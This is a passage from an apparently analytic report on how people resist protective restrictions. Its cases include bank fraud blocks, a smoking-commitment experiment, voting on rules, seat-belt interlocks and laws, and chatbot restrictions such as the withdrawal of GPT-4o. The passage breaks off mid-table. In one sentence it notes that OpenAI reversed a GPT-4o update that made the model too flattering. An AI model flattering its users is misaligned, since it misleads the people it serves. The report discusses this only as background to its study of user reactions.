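An appeal gives the customer a say only after the bank has blocked her payment. The bank could involve her earlier by asking her to agree to blocks in advance or by letting its customers vote on them. It could also let her lift a block herself, or offer her another way to do what she wanted. Any of these might make her less angry. But people who agree to a restriction tend to be those who would have minded it least, so a bank could easily mistake their milder reaction for an effect of consent.

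### Agreeing to a restriction in advance

People sometimes choose to restrict their own options. Gamblers can ask a casino to turn them away, and in Britain the GAMSTOP scheme lets them block themselves from every licensed gambling website for six months to five years, with no way to cancel early. Results from such schemes are hard to interpret because gamblers who sign up have often already decided to stop.

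Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) avoided this problem in an experiment with smokers in the Philippines. A bank's marketers approached 2,000 smokers in the street and offered a randomly chosen 781 of them a contract to quit. A smoker who signed paid at least 50 pesos (about $1) into an account and could add more every week for six months, but could not take any out. The bank then returned the money if he passed a urine test for nicotine, and gave it all to charity if he failed or missed the test.

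Only 83 of the 781 people offered the contract signed it, or about 11%. Nearly three-quarters of the 781 had said they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives, but only about one in eight of these signed. Even among those who wanted to stop immediately, fewer than one in five signed. Convenience also mattered, with 12% signing when the bank offered to collect their deposits every week, compared with 4% when they would have had to visit a branch.

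Smokers who were offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass a surprise test a year later than those who were not, depending on what one assumes about people who did not take the test. Other smokers in the experiment were offered cards with pictures of rotten teeth or blackened lungs, which had no significant effect even though more than 99% of people accepted them. The contract seems to have helped, but few smokers accepted it.

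Some of the benefit may not have come from the restriction. In the largest wave of the experiment, 49 of the 515 smokers offered the contract signed it. A year later, about 59 of the 515 passed the test, counting everyone who missed it as a smoker. About 44 would have passed at the rate of smokers who received neither contract nor cards. Only nine of the 59 had signed, so even if all nine succeeded because of the contract, six of the 15 extra successes were among people who had turned it down. Giné and colleagues suggest that knowing about the contract may have made quitting seem more achievable. Chance could also explain a difference this small.

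If customers took up a voluntary lock on their savings at the same rate, 89 out of 100 future fraud victims would have no protection. The true number could be higher, because the smokers who signed knew what tempted them, while few people expect to fall for a romance scam. Of the smokers who signed, 74% expected to quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who refused, and more of them already avoided situations that made them want to smoke.

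### The person who agreed earlier and objects now

Two-thirds of the smokers who signed failed the test at six months. Most of them had already stopped paying in. About 89% missed three deposits in a row, compared with 14% of those who passed. They had an average of 277 pesos at stake, while those who passed had 1,080. The contract never made smoking impossible, and a smoker who changed his mind could abandon it fairly cheaply.

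A lock on savings leaves less room for a change of mind. Suppose the bank's customer reads about scams in January and locks her savings so that any withdrawal takes a week. In March she meets a man online, and in June she wants to send him £10,000 immediately. The bank refuses and reminds her that she chose the lock.

Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. A gambler who bars himself from gambling sites for six months and asks to return after three is in the same position. He signed up because he expected to ask and wanted to be refused. If the sites let people back in whenever they changed their minds, the scheme would keep out only those who could have stayed away without it.

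The customer has a better argument than the gambler. She can say that she locked her savings to keep them from swindlers, and that her fiancé isn't one. In January she would have agreed that the money should be available for a genuine emergency. Her wishes have hardly changed. She and the bank disagree about whether her fiancé is a swindler, and her earlier consent gives the bank no special knowledge of that. But she did agree in January to the week's delay, which gives somebody time to check.

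A better lock would have her decide in January what should open it early. She might require that she has met the recipient in person or that her sister agrees. Either condition could allow a payment to a nephew while stopping most payments to romance swindlers. The bank would then apply her own standard of proof instead of deciding how sincere she sounds.

On the legitimacy view, she should be less angry because she authorized the lock herself. Reactance theory gives less reason to expect this, because she still loses an option she now wants. The smoking experiment doesn't settle the question, because it measured quitting but not resentment. The self-binding students in Uhl's early-rising experiment disapproved somewhat of interference, but they were judging a restriction somebody else had imposed, and they had not changed their minds about wanting it.

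### Voting for a rule

A group can also consent to a rule by voting for it. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested whether voting for a rule makes people follow it more willingly. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four. In each of ten rounds, a student was randomly paired with another member of her group, and each chose whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows how many points she earned, with 50 points worth a dollar.

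| Her choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, no fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

Without a fine, she earns more by defecting whatever her partner does. The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected on a cooperative partner, before playing another ten rounds. If p is the chance that her partner cooperates, the fine makes cooperation the better choice when

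50p + 10(1 − p) > 48p + 40(1 − p)

This is true only when p is above about 94%, so the fine gives her a reason to cooperate only if she is almost sure of her partner.

In the first round after the vote, 72% of students cooperated in groups that had voted for the fine. People who vote for such a fine may be more cooperative anyway, which would distort a simple comparison with groups that had the fine imposed on them. So after everyone had voted, a computer decided at random whether to count the group's votes. If it ignored them, it also decided at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether their votes or the computer had decided whether there would be a fine.

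Dal Bó and colleagues could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, and who differed only in how the fine was introduced. The table shows how many of them cooperated in the first round under the fine.

| How the student had voted | Group's vote imposed the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
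| All students | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row combines the effect of voting with a difference in how the students in each column had voted. About three-quarters of the students in the first column had voted for the fine, compared with about half in the second. If both columns had the same mix of voters as the whole experiment (53% in favour), the totals would be about 63% and 50%. The gap would shrink from 22 points to 13, so selection accounts for the other nine.

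Voting therefore did increase cooperation, but at first only among people who wanted the fine. Opponents initially cooperated equally often whoever had imposed it. In some later rounds they cooperated more when the group had chosen the fine, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated. This is discouraging for a bank, because the customers most likely to resist a block are those who would have voted against it.

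Supporters might have cooperated more because they learned from winning the vote that others in their group agreed with them. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran extra sessions with 148 students. Some learned that at least two of the four people in their group had voted for the fine before the computer imposed it. Among supporters who knew this, 62.5% cooperated, well short of 82%. Information about the votes therefore explains little of the effect. A joint decision may still have made cooperation seem like the obvious choice, and with a threshold of 94%, a little extra confidence in one's partner could matter a lot.

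The block protects the customer's savings whatever other customers do, so she has no partner to worry about. *The Democracy Effect*, a later study by Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, gives some reason to think this matters. They again found an effect of voting when they analyzed the 2010 data with a new statistical method, but found none in a new experiment in which each participant's earnings did not depend on other people's effort.

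Results elsewhere are also mixed. Markussen and Tyran (2023), in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, list many experiments in which people cooperate more under a rule they voted for. They also list a considerable number with no clear effect and a few in which voting made things worse, especially for outvoted minorities. They think culture affects the results. In one experiment, Chinese students and workers cooperated most when the experimenters imposed the rule.

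Evidence on people who are outvoted is particularly confusing. In *Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games*, Gallier (2017) had groups of three vote on a rule that everyone should give all their money to a common fund. Obeying cost 10 points and the fine for disobeying was only 4, so selfish people would still break the rule. After accounting for selection and for what the vote revealed about other people, Gallier found no overall effect of voting. A 2019 version of the paper suggests that opponents were more willing to obey when the majority had actually made the decision. Markussen and Tyran say the published version found the reverse, with supporters more willing to obey and outvoted opponents less willing by the same amount.

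Any benefit from a vote may also be easily lost. *Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance* (Apffelstaedt and Freundt, 2020) found in an online experiment on dividing income that buying votes or excluding some voters reduced compliance about as much as holding no election. In Tausch's *Inherited Institutions*, participants who inherited a rule from an earlier group cooperated no more when that group had chosen it by vote than when it had been imposed at random. A bank that polled its customers this year might therefore get no more cooperation from those who join next year.

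### Letting people set the restriction aside

An override lets the customer take control when she wants it, which may be long after any vote. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reports the best-known experiments on this idea. Participants forecast students' test scores and earned more for accuracy. They could rely on their own judgment or on a statistical model that was imperfect but usually better. In one experiment, about a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. In another, almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to two points as when they could adjust them by up to ten.

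Later work supports the general idea but suggests a smaller effect. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, in *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), found that the chance to adjust an algorithm's recommendations made people 7 percentage points more likely to choose it over an equally accurate human. But participants were least likely to correct the recommendations that were furthest off, so their involvement did not make up for the algorithm's worst mistakes. Schaap and Bosse also found that having the final say usually made participants more willing to accept an algorithm.

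People want a similar power over AI that acts for them. Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025), in *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, held focus groups with 11 experts and 26 potential users, recruited from a Dutch law faculty. The groups discussed an imaginary assistant that would answer websites' requests for personal data. Participants liked the idea of saving time, but said the assistant should not act without their approval and that they should be able to override it. But an assistant that has to ask about every request saves little time. The researchers mention an earlier study in which some people disliked even personalized recommendations because they feared losing control.

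The focus groups suggest that people become warier as an assistant does more by itself, but they did not measure how quickly acceptance falls. The assistant was also meant to carry out preferences users had already given it, whereas a fraud block stops customers from doing what they have just asked to do.

All of these experiments concern whether people will use an algorithm, and none had an algorithm protecting someone from a choice she was determined to make. For a protective block, an override has an obvious cost, because some of the people who use it will be those the block was meant to save. Take the bank that blocks 1,000 payments, 800 of them to swindlers and 200 to honest people. It adds a button marked "send anyway", and 180 of the 200 customers with honest recipients press it. If a wrongly blocked payment costs a customer £3,000, the button saves these customers £540,000. But every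 victim who presses it loses £10,000. If v is the share of the 800 victims who do, the button does more good than harm only if

8,000,000v < 540,000

This is true when fewer than about 7% of victims would press the button. If we also value each of the 1,000 customers' freedom to decide for herself at £500, the limit rises to only 13%. In a romance scam, far more victims than that would probably press the button, since some keep paying even after the police warn them.

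The bank could hold the £10,000 but let the customer send £200 immediately, a small concession like the two-point adjustment in Dietvorst and colleagues' study. If people mainly want some influence over the result, this might calm her while putting little of her money at risk. But a swindler could take £200 a week, or £10,400 a year, so the bank would have to limit how often she could send it.

An override can also depend on evidence. For example, a bank could require the recipient to show identification at a branch before it lifts a block, which honest recipients will find much easier than swindlers. An override that only requires customers to insist favours the most determined ones, and a swindler can coach his victim to insist.

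### Reminding people that they are free

A simple way to reduce resistance is to tell people they are free to refuse. In an experiment that Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual published in 2000, a stranger in France asked passers-by for money for the bus. About 10% gave some, but nearly half did when he added that they were free to accept or refuse. Christopher Carpenter (2013) pooled 42 studies of this technique and found that it made people more likely to agree in most settings, though the effect was weaker when they did not have to act immediately.

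People really could refuse these requests. A bank can truthfully add such a reminder to a warning, and it might make the customer more willing to listen. The bank can't truthfully add it to a block, because she isn't free to make the payment. It could tell her that she can still appeal, spend her money on other things or move to another bank, but the studies of the phrase give little idea of whether that would help. A customer who has just lost the one option she wanted might take it as mockery.

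### Offering another way to the same end

Brehm expected people to feel less reactance when something else would meet the same need. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) explains this with goal systems theory, which treats an action as a means to one or more goals. People want to do something to the extent that they think it will achieve their goal, and it seems less essential once they know of another way to achieve it. By this reasoning, a bank should find out what the payment is for before deciding what to offer instead.

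Schumpe and Leander describe a 2015 experiment by Shen in which people read a forceful message about skin cancer. People who were given a choice of sunscreen or clothing for protection felt less reactance than people who read about only one. In another study, environmental activists watched a video of a violent protest against a building site. Activists who also saw peaceful ways to campaign thought the violent group was less useful and were less interested in joining it. The second study did not measure reactance, and neither study took away an option that people already had.

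A substitute may not help if it serves a different goal, such as when someone who wants to light a fire gets advice on something else. This could be why the chatbot redirections in Zheng and colleagues' study annoyed people about as much as explained refusals did.

The customer's goal might be to get her fiancé out of hospital. The bank could offer to pay the hospital directly, once it has checked that the hospital exists and is treating him. This would meet his need as well as a transfer would if he is genuine. A swindler would have to explain why the money must go to his own account, and his excuses may persuade her that he is lying, even if the bank could not. Unlike an override, this substitute prevents most of the harm. But it may not satisfy her if she is paying to prove her love.

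The theory also gives reason to doubt that warnings work. An action that damages one goal can seem especially good for another, just as a forbidden dessert can seem especially delicious. Schumpe and Leander mention a pilot study in which people read about the negative consequences of a harmful behaviour. Those loosely committed to their goal became less willing to engage in the behaviour, but the highly committed became more willing. If this holds for fraud, telling a devoted customer how much she is risking could make the payment seem like a greater act of love.

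### Whether accepted terms of service count as consent

Most banks would rely on a clause in their terms of service that lets them stop suspicious payments, rather than on a vote or a voluntary lock. Every customer would accept the clause when opening an account. This is consent in form, because the customer whose payments are blocked agreed to it beforehand.

This consent is weak in substance. Xu and colleagues point out that people often skip privacy notices, which makes their acceptance less meaningful, and that companies usually offer the terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. A customer who has not read the clause does not know what she has agreed to. If every other bank has the same clause, she could avoid it only by doing without a bank account. The experts in the focus groups had a similar worry that people might one day depend on privacy assistants so heavily that they could not realistically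 refuse to use one.

Some users in the groups who had studied data protection law also doubted that an assistant could give valid consent on their behalf under European rules. A customer who had agreed to let her bank stop fraud could raise the related objection that she had not agreed to let its AI decide that her fiancé was a scammer.

Accepting the terms is also unlikely to make her resist less. In the Brown University experiment, the vote at first made a difference only to people who had wanted the rule. Everyone who opens an account accepts the terms, so acceptance doesn't show which customers want the hold. The bank would learn more by asking her separately whether she wants it to hold first payments to new recipients for three days, with "yes" and "no" equally easy to choose. Some people would say no, so a yes would be evidence that she wants the hold.

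### Consent or selection

Suppose that 11% of a bank's customers choose such a hold, and that 5% of them complain when it delays a payment. If the bank took this low rate as a reason to impose the hold on everyone, and 40% of the other customers would complain, the overall rate would be about 36%. In this invented example, the first customers complained less because they already wanted a hold, not because agreeing to it changed their attitude.

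The smoking experiment shows that such differences between volunteers and others exist, and the voting experiment shows that choosing a rule can sometimes have an effect of its own. A bank could test which matters more for protective blocks by borrowing the design of the voting experiment. It would ask every customer in a trial whether she wanted the hold, follow the answers of half of them, and decide by lottery for the rest. It would then tell each customer whether her answer or the lottery had decided the outcome.

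If consent itself reduces resistance, then among customers who said yes, those who got the hold by choice should complain less and look for fewer ways around it than those who got it by lottery. If the two groups behave alike, asking for consent only identifies the customers who did not mind the hold. The customers who said no but got the hold anyway would show how much resistance the bank could expect if it made the hold compulsory. The trial would probably understate that resistance, because it would include only people willing to accept a lottery.

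## What happened when cars and safety laws restricted people for their own protection

Governments have restricted drivers and passengers for their own protection for more than fifty years, so we can see what people did as well as what they told researchers. In 1974, many Americans disconnected a device that stopped their cars from starting until they fastened their seat belts, and Congress soon barred regulators from requiring it. Ten years later, states began passing laws that required people to wear seat belts, and nearly all of those laws have lasted.

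### The car that would not start

By the early 1970s, American cars came with seat belts, but few people wore them, and persuasion had failed. *Safety Sells*, a history from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the car insurers' research body, describes two attempts to get more people to wear them. In one city, half of 13,000 cable subscribers received frequent television messages about belts, but they wore them no more than the other half did. New cars from 1972 had a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if the driver did not buckle up. Observers saw 18% of drivers in these cars wearing belts, compared with 16% in cars without the warning, a difference that could easily be chance.

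The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, then required an ignition interlock in new cars without airbags or other automatic protection, starting on 15 August 1973. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), the engine would start only if the people in the front seats had latched their belts, or pulled them out by more than four inches, after sitting down. Drivers could no longer fool the system by leaving the belt buckled behind them, as many had done with the buzzer. If they unbuckled later, a warning sounded but the car kept going. The interlock therefore removed the option of starting the car unbelted, even just to idle the engine.

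The ignition interlock increased seat belt use at first. In six urban areas, observers saw 59% of drivers of 1974 cars wearing belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer. NHTSA found 67% and 28% in 19 cities. Some of the gain may have come from better belts, because regulators had also begun to require a single belt for lap and shoulder.

Even so, between a third and two-fifths of drivers in interlock cars were unbelted. They had presumably disconnected the device, pulled out the belt without latching it, or unbuckled after starting. In a study of rental cars before the launch, about a third of drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car, roughly the same share as later drove unbelted.

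In the same study, renters wore belts on 23% of trips without a device, 49% to 51% with a buzzer and 56% with an interlock. The buzzer worked nearly as well as the interlock in rental cars but had almost no effect in people's own cars, probably because renters are less likely to tamper with a car. Tampering also weakened the interlock, but much of its effect remained. This supports the idea that annoyance reduces the effect of a warning more easily than the effect of a block.

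### Complaint, tampering and repeal

By 19 October 1973, two months after the requirement began, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock. The agency estimated that over 98% of the writers opposed the device as cumbersome, inconvenient or an infringement on individual rights. Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar who co-wrote a history of car-safety regulation, says Congress received more complaints about the interlock than about President Nixon's "Saturday Night Massacre", the firing of the Watergate prosecutor that same month.

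Letter-writers are not typical drivers. When IIHS surveyed people with 1974 cars, at least 29% named the interlock among the features they liked least, which is a large share for one feature but far below 98%.

Some of the anger was about malfunctions. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes seat sensors that registered groceries as passengers and a bypass button that sometimes failed. Many drivers got around the device, in some cars by unplugging it, and garage staff often helped. Federal rules did not prevent this because they covered only what the factory installed, as NHTSA told a senator who asked about disconnection in November 1974.

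In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to forbid the interlock requirement, after a debate in which members repeatedly described stranded motorists and appealed to individual liberty. The Senate voted 64 to 21 for a similar measure in September, and President Ford signed the final law in late October. It barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock, or a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The House vote may overstate how many legislators objected to the interlock itself, because the same amendment let car buyers avoid paying for airbags, which the amendment's sponsor said would cost $200 to $300 per car.

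Brehm's theory predicts that drivers would be angry even at an interlock that never malfunctioned. The weighing view implies that drivers had good reason to object to an interlock that left them stranded, especially if they doubted that belts helped. In a 1978 survey, many people who did not wear belts thought belts posed serious safety problems. The interlock both removed a choice and malfunctioned, so drivers' opposition to it fits both views.

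The interlock's origins give some support to the legitimacy view. In 1971, Ford Motor Company executives complained to Nixon about the cost of airbags, and he then told an aide to stop the airbag rules. IIHS thinks the interlock most likely emerged from the negotiations that followed, as a way to delay airbags. NHTSA cited no research on whether the interlock would work, because none existed. But a congressman revealed the White House's role only in August 1974, during the House debate, so that role can hardly explain the letters written the previous autumn.

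### The lesson regulators drew

The Transportation Research Board concluded that the interlock was intrusive and that regulators had introduced it too quickly, with too little testing. The then head of NHTSA later said he felt the interlock had saved lives. In 1974 the agency had estimated that interlocks in every car would prevent 7,000 deaths a year.

The failure also made regulators wary of other devices. In 1976 the transportation secretary suspended a requirement for airbags or automatic belts because he expected the public to resist it. His successor restored it, but a later secretary cancelled it, partly because NHTSA feared it would turn people against safety rules in general.

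In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that NHTSA had cancelled the requirement without properly considering an obvious alternative, requiring airbags. Five of the nine justices also found that the agency could not rely on the public's anger at the interlock without explaining why automatic belts that people could not detach would provoke the same reaction.

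Airbags turned out differently, even though they also remove an option. Buyers can no longer choose a new car without airbags, but drivers don't have to do anything on each trip to use them. In the 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection by two to one over using technology or fines to make people wear belts, and airbags later proved popular. If losing any option were enough to provoke resistance, people would have resented airbags too. Brehm could reply that hardly anyone valued the freedom to drive without one.

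### Laws that made people wear belts

New York's seat belt law, the first in any American state, took effect on 1 December 1984. Voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed their states' belt laws in 1986, though both states later brought them back. By 1992, 42 states had passed a belt law, and belt use had risen from 14% to 62%, according to the Transportation Research Board. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* gives a rate of 91.3% for adults in front seats in 2025.

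NHTSA blamed the opposition to the interlock partly on low belt use, which was between 11% and 14% at the time. But belt use was just as low when New York's law began, so this can't be the whole explanation. By then people may have been more convinced of the benefit. Marist Poll cites a 1985 study in which 86% of Americans believed belts saved lives.

The laws also restricted drivers less than the interlock did. The interlock applied to every trip, but a driver who ignored a belt law could still start the car and would seldom meet a police officer. In 2002 belt use averaged 80% in states where police could stop a driver for being unbelted alone, and 69% in the others. If people accept restrictions more readily when they can't escape them, they should have accepted the interlock more readily than the laws. Laurin and colleagues could reply, as with the Welsh speed limit, that the interlock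 was never absolute because people could unplug it.

In 1984, a federal rule offered to drop the coming requirement for airbags or automatic belts if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws, and carmakers lobbied hard for those laws. Their wish to avoid airbags probably helped to produce both the interlock and the belt laws, so it can't explain why only one of them lasted.

The surveys that found opposition to seat belt laws falling after the laws passed are better evidence of public approval than high belt use, since some people buckle up only to avoid a fine.

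### Hong Kong's twelve-day rule

On 25 January 2026 Hong Kong began requiring bus passengers to wear a seat belt if their seat had one, with penalties of up to HK$5,000 or three months in prison. The government repealed the rule on 6 February.

Ministers defended the rule by pointing to a 2018 bus crash that killed 19 people. The committee that reviewed the crash had asked the government only to study the costs and benefits of fitting more seat belts, and to consider making people wear them. Officials consulted the bus industry but not the public, and a legislative committee examined the rule in one three-hour meeting.

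Passengers soon complained of broken belts and belts too short to fit over thick clothes. One man was stuck in his seat for 45 minutes because someone had stuffed foil into the buckle. Critics objected that the penalties were harsher than those for speeding. Some passengers avoided the risk of a penalty by standing, which the rule allowed. The rule may therefore have put these passengers in more danger, since standing was probably more dangerous than sitting unbelted. More than 70% of the people killed in Hong Kong bus accidents over the previous decade had been standing, according to a count by the newspaper *Ming Pao*.

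On 29 January Doreen Kong, a former legislator who had sat on the committee, pointed out that the rule's wording seemed to cover only buses first registered on or after 25 January 2026. The government had been telling passengers that the rule applied to every bus with seat belts. The next day the transport minister admitted the flaw and said the government would repeal the provision.

It is hard to say whether the rule was repealed because of its wording or its unpopularity. Legislators could easily have corrected the wording if the rule had been popular, but the rule might also have survived its unpopularity if the wording had been sound, since ministers had spent the week defending it. The minister said the government would consult the legislature on a new text before reintroducing the requirement, so the repeal was not meant to be permanent.

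### Speed assistance in European cars

Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the European Union have had to include intelligent speed assistance, which works out the speed limit from cameras, maps or both. When the driver exceeds the limit, the system makes a sound or vibration, pushes back on the accelerator pedal, or reduces the engine's power, depending on the car. The driver can always override it by pressing the accelerator harder. She can also switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

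Because drivers can override the system so easily, it is in effect a persistent warning. A driver who dislikes it has to reject it again on every trip, so the share of trips on which drivers switch it off would measure resistance better than a survey. That share would still combine different motives, since one driver may resent a car that corrects her while another may be happy with the idea but tired of a camera that misreads signs.

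### Cars that detect drunk drivers

In 2021, Congress passed a law that comes closer to an AI system removing an option. The law required NHTSA to mandate technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The technology would have to work passively, without the driver blowing into a tube. It might use sensors to measure alcohol in the driver's breath or through the skin, or cameras to detect signs of impairment in eye movements and facial features.

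The restriction would protect other people on the road as well as drunk drivers themselves. Crashes involving at least one driver over the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30% of American road deaths. Burke reports in *US House rejects effort to defund mandate on anti-drunken driving tech* that Representative Debbie Dingell pushed for the law after a drunk driver killed a Michigan family in 2019.

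NHTSA was supposed to issue the rule by November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. Fix's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026) reports that the agency had not formally proposed it by late October 2026. NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), says the main reason is that current technology still makes far too many mistakes near the legal limit. Another problem is what the car should do if it detects impairment while moving, because stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

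NHTSA warns that even 99.9% accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of errors a year. The total could be higher still if every car had the system. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and by one estimate that NHTSA cites, about 127 million of them involve a driver impaired by alcohol. If the system were right 99.9% of the time for both sober and impaired drivers, then each year it would stop

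- 0.999 × 127 million ≈ 127 million trips by impaired drivers
- 0.001 × 226.9 billion ≈ 227 million trips by sober drivers

Almost two-thirds of the stops would be mistakes, because sober trips are so much more common. A sober driver who made 1,000 trips a year would be stranded about once a year on average. People with a trait that the cameras mistook for drunkenness, such as an eye condition, would be stranded far more often. They would have good reason to object even if they strongly supported stopping drunk drivers. The interlock also provoked stories of stranded motorists, but a driver could usually get the car to start by buckling up. A driver wrongly judged to be drunk is already sober, so she has no equivalent remedy.

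Some members of Congress have repeatedly tried to stop the requirement, which they call a "kill switch". In November 2023 the House rejected an amendment to block its funding by 229 votes to 201, according to The Federalist (2023). It rejected another by 268 to 164 on 22 January 2026, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). Republican votes to block the funding fell from 199 to 160, based on the party figures in The Federalist and in NOLN's *Effort to Block Impaired-Driving Tech Fails* (2026).

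The attempts have continued. In spring 2026 Roy (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, and Burlison (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*, each proposed repealing the requirement outright. In July Representative Scott Perry was promoting a separate repeal bill on grounds of privacy and cost, according to McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*

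Nobody has yet experienced the restriction these people oppose, and some of them may be objecting to something nobody has proposed. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* responds to a wave of social media posts about supposed surveillance cameras and kill switches. If Laurin is right that opinion polls exaggerate how much people will oppose a rule once it is in force, these campaigns may too. But a system that stranded sober drivers could easily make people angrier than they are now.

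NHTSA has become cautious about other automated systems too. In November 2026 it proposed delaying stricter rules on automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 2031. The agency's head said the extra time would help make the systems reliable and "trusted by American drivers" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Safety campaigners called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Waiting may prevent another backlash like the one in 1974, but people will die in crashes that the technology could have prevented.

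### What the cases have in common

| Case | Option removed | Who benefits | Consultation | Override | Errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US interlock, 1973 | Starting a car unbelted | Mainly the wearer | Public rulemaking and talks with carmakers | Bypass button, or unplugging it | Many reported, rate unknown | Congress ended it within 15 months |
| US belt laws, from 1984 | Legally riding unbelted | Mainly the wearer | State legislatures | None in law, but people can risk a fine | No automated decision | Nearly all lasted |
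| Hong Kong bus rule, 2026 | Legally sitting unbelted | Mainly the wearer | Industry, not the public | None in law, but people can stand | Broken and short belts | Repealed after 12 days |
| EU speed assistance | None, because of the override | Driver and others | EU legislation | Accelerator or off switch | Can misread limits | In all new cars from July 2024 |
| US impaired-driving technology | Driving when the car detects impairment | Driver and others | More than 3,000 public comments | Undecided | "Unacceptably high" near the limit | No rule by October 2026 |

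The interlock is the strongest case for reactance theory, because drivers complained about their rights, restored the lost option themselves and got the law changed. The belt laws support the view that resistance fades, although growing confidence in belts would have had the same effect. Hong Kong's rule fits the legitimacy view, given the lack of consultation and the harsh penalties, but passengers also had practical reasons to think the rule was not worth the trouble. The weighing view best explains why errors matter in the impaired-driving case, where a false alarm burdens a sober driver without protecting them. European speed assistance shows how regulators can avoid the conflict by leaving drivers in control, although this lets the fastest drivers ignore the system.

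None of the cases is a clean test, because they differ in several ways at once. The interlock was automatic, faulty and limited to new cars, while the belt laws relied on police, had no sensors to fail and covered old cars too. Any of these differences could explain why the laws lasted.

### Why famous failures can't give a failure rate

The interlock and the Hong Kong rule are famous because they failed, and few people write about restrictions that cause no trouble. For instance, most modern automatic cars won't shift out of park unless the driver presses the brake. This is also an interlock, but hardly anyone thinks of it as a loss of freedom.

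Suppose governments introduce 100 protective restrictions and later repeal 10. If journalists and historians write about 8 of the 10 that were repealed but only 9 of the 90 that lasted, a reader who collects every published case will find that 8 out of 17, or 47%, were repealed, although the true rate is 10%.

The record also leaves out restrictions that officials abandoned because they expected a backlash. Some of these would have failed, and others might have become as ordinary as the seat belt. To estimate a real rate, researchers would need a list of restrictions made as each was introduced, before its outcome was known. The 19 original federal car-safety standards could be a start, though many such standards govern how carmakers build cars rather than what drivers may do. Researchers would then have to follow each restriction for the same number of years and count complaints and workarounds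 as well as repeals, since a rule can remain law long after most people have stopped obeying it.

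## What happened when chatbots refused, rerouted or excluded users for safety

The company behind a chatbot can remove an option for millions of people overnight, and users can't have a mechanic disconnect the restriction as they might in a car. Since August 2025, OpenAI has withdrawn a popular model and begun routing emotional messages to a stricter one, Character.AI has ended open-ended chat for minors, and Anthropic has routed questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Users objected each time, and the companies sometimes gave way. But some of these restrictions mainly protect other people, and the most famous protest was over what was mostly a product upgrade.

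### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days from May 2024. Many people built their work around it, and some came to think of it as a friend. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours after requests from paying customers, and GPT-4o returned as a "legacy" option. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases one user who called GPT-5 a disaster but found life semi-acceptable again once the older models were back.

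Protecting users was at most a minor reason for the withdrawal. OpenAI promoted GPT-5 as its most advanced model. It also listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, as Wu notes, and it had earlier reversed an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. But OpenAI would probably not have brought GPT-4o back within a day if it had thought the model dangerous. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The protests therefore show how people react to losing an option they value, but provide little evidence of how they react to protection.

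On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Users had two weeks' notice and, as a substitute, could now adjust the warmth of newer models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes a second revolt before the deadline. Protest had worked six months earlier, so this fits Laurin and colleagues' idea that people resist what they think they can still prevent. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though for a service as large as ChatGPT that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

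### What the protesters wrote about

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts from 381 accounts on X, dated 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post for ten signs of dependence on the model. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it as a tool. Some users had named their chatbots, and one wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

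Lai then tested what turned private distress into collective protest. A computer searched each post for phrases about losing a choice and graded the post on a scale from no such phrases to openly coercive words such as "forced". It identified rights-based protest by words about consent and users' rights, and relational protest by words about grief, friendship and betrayal.

| Wording about a lost choice | Posts | Rights-based protest | Relational protest |
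|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
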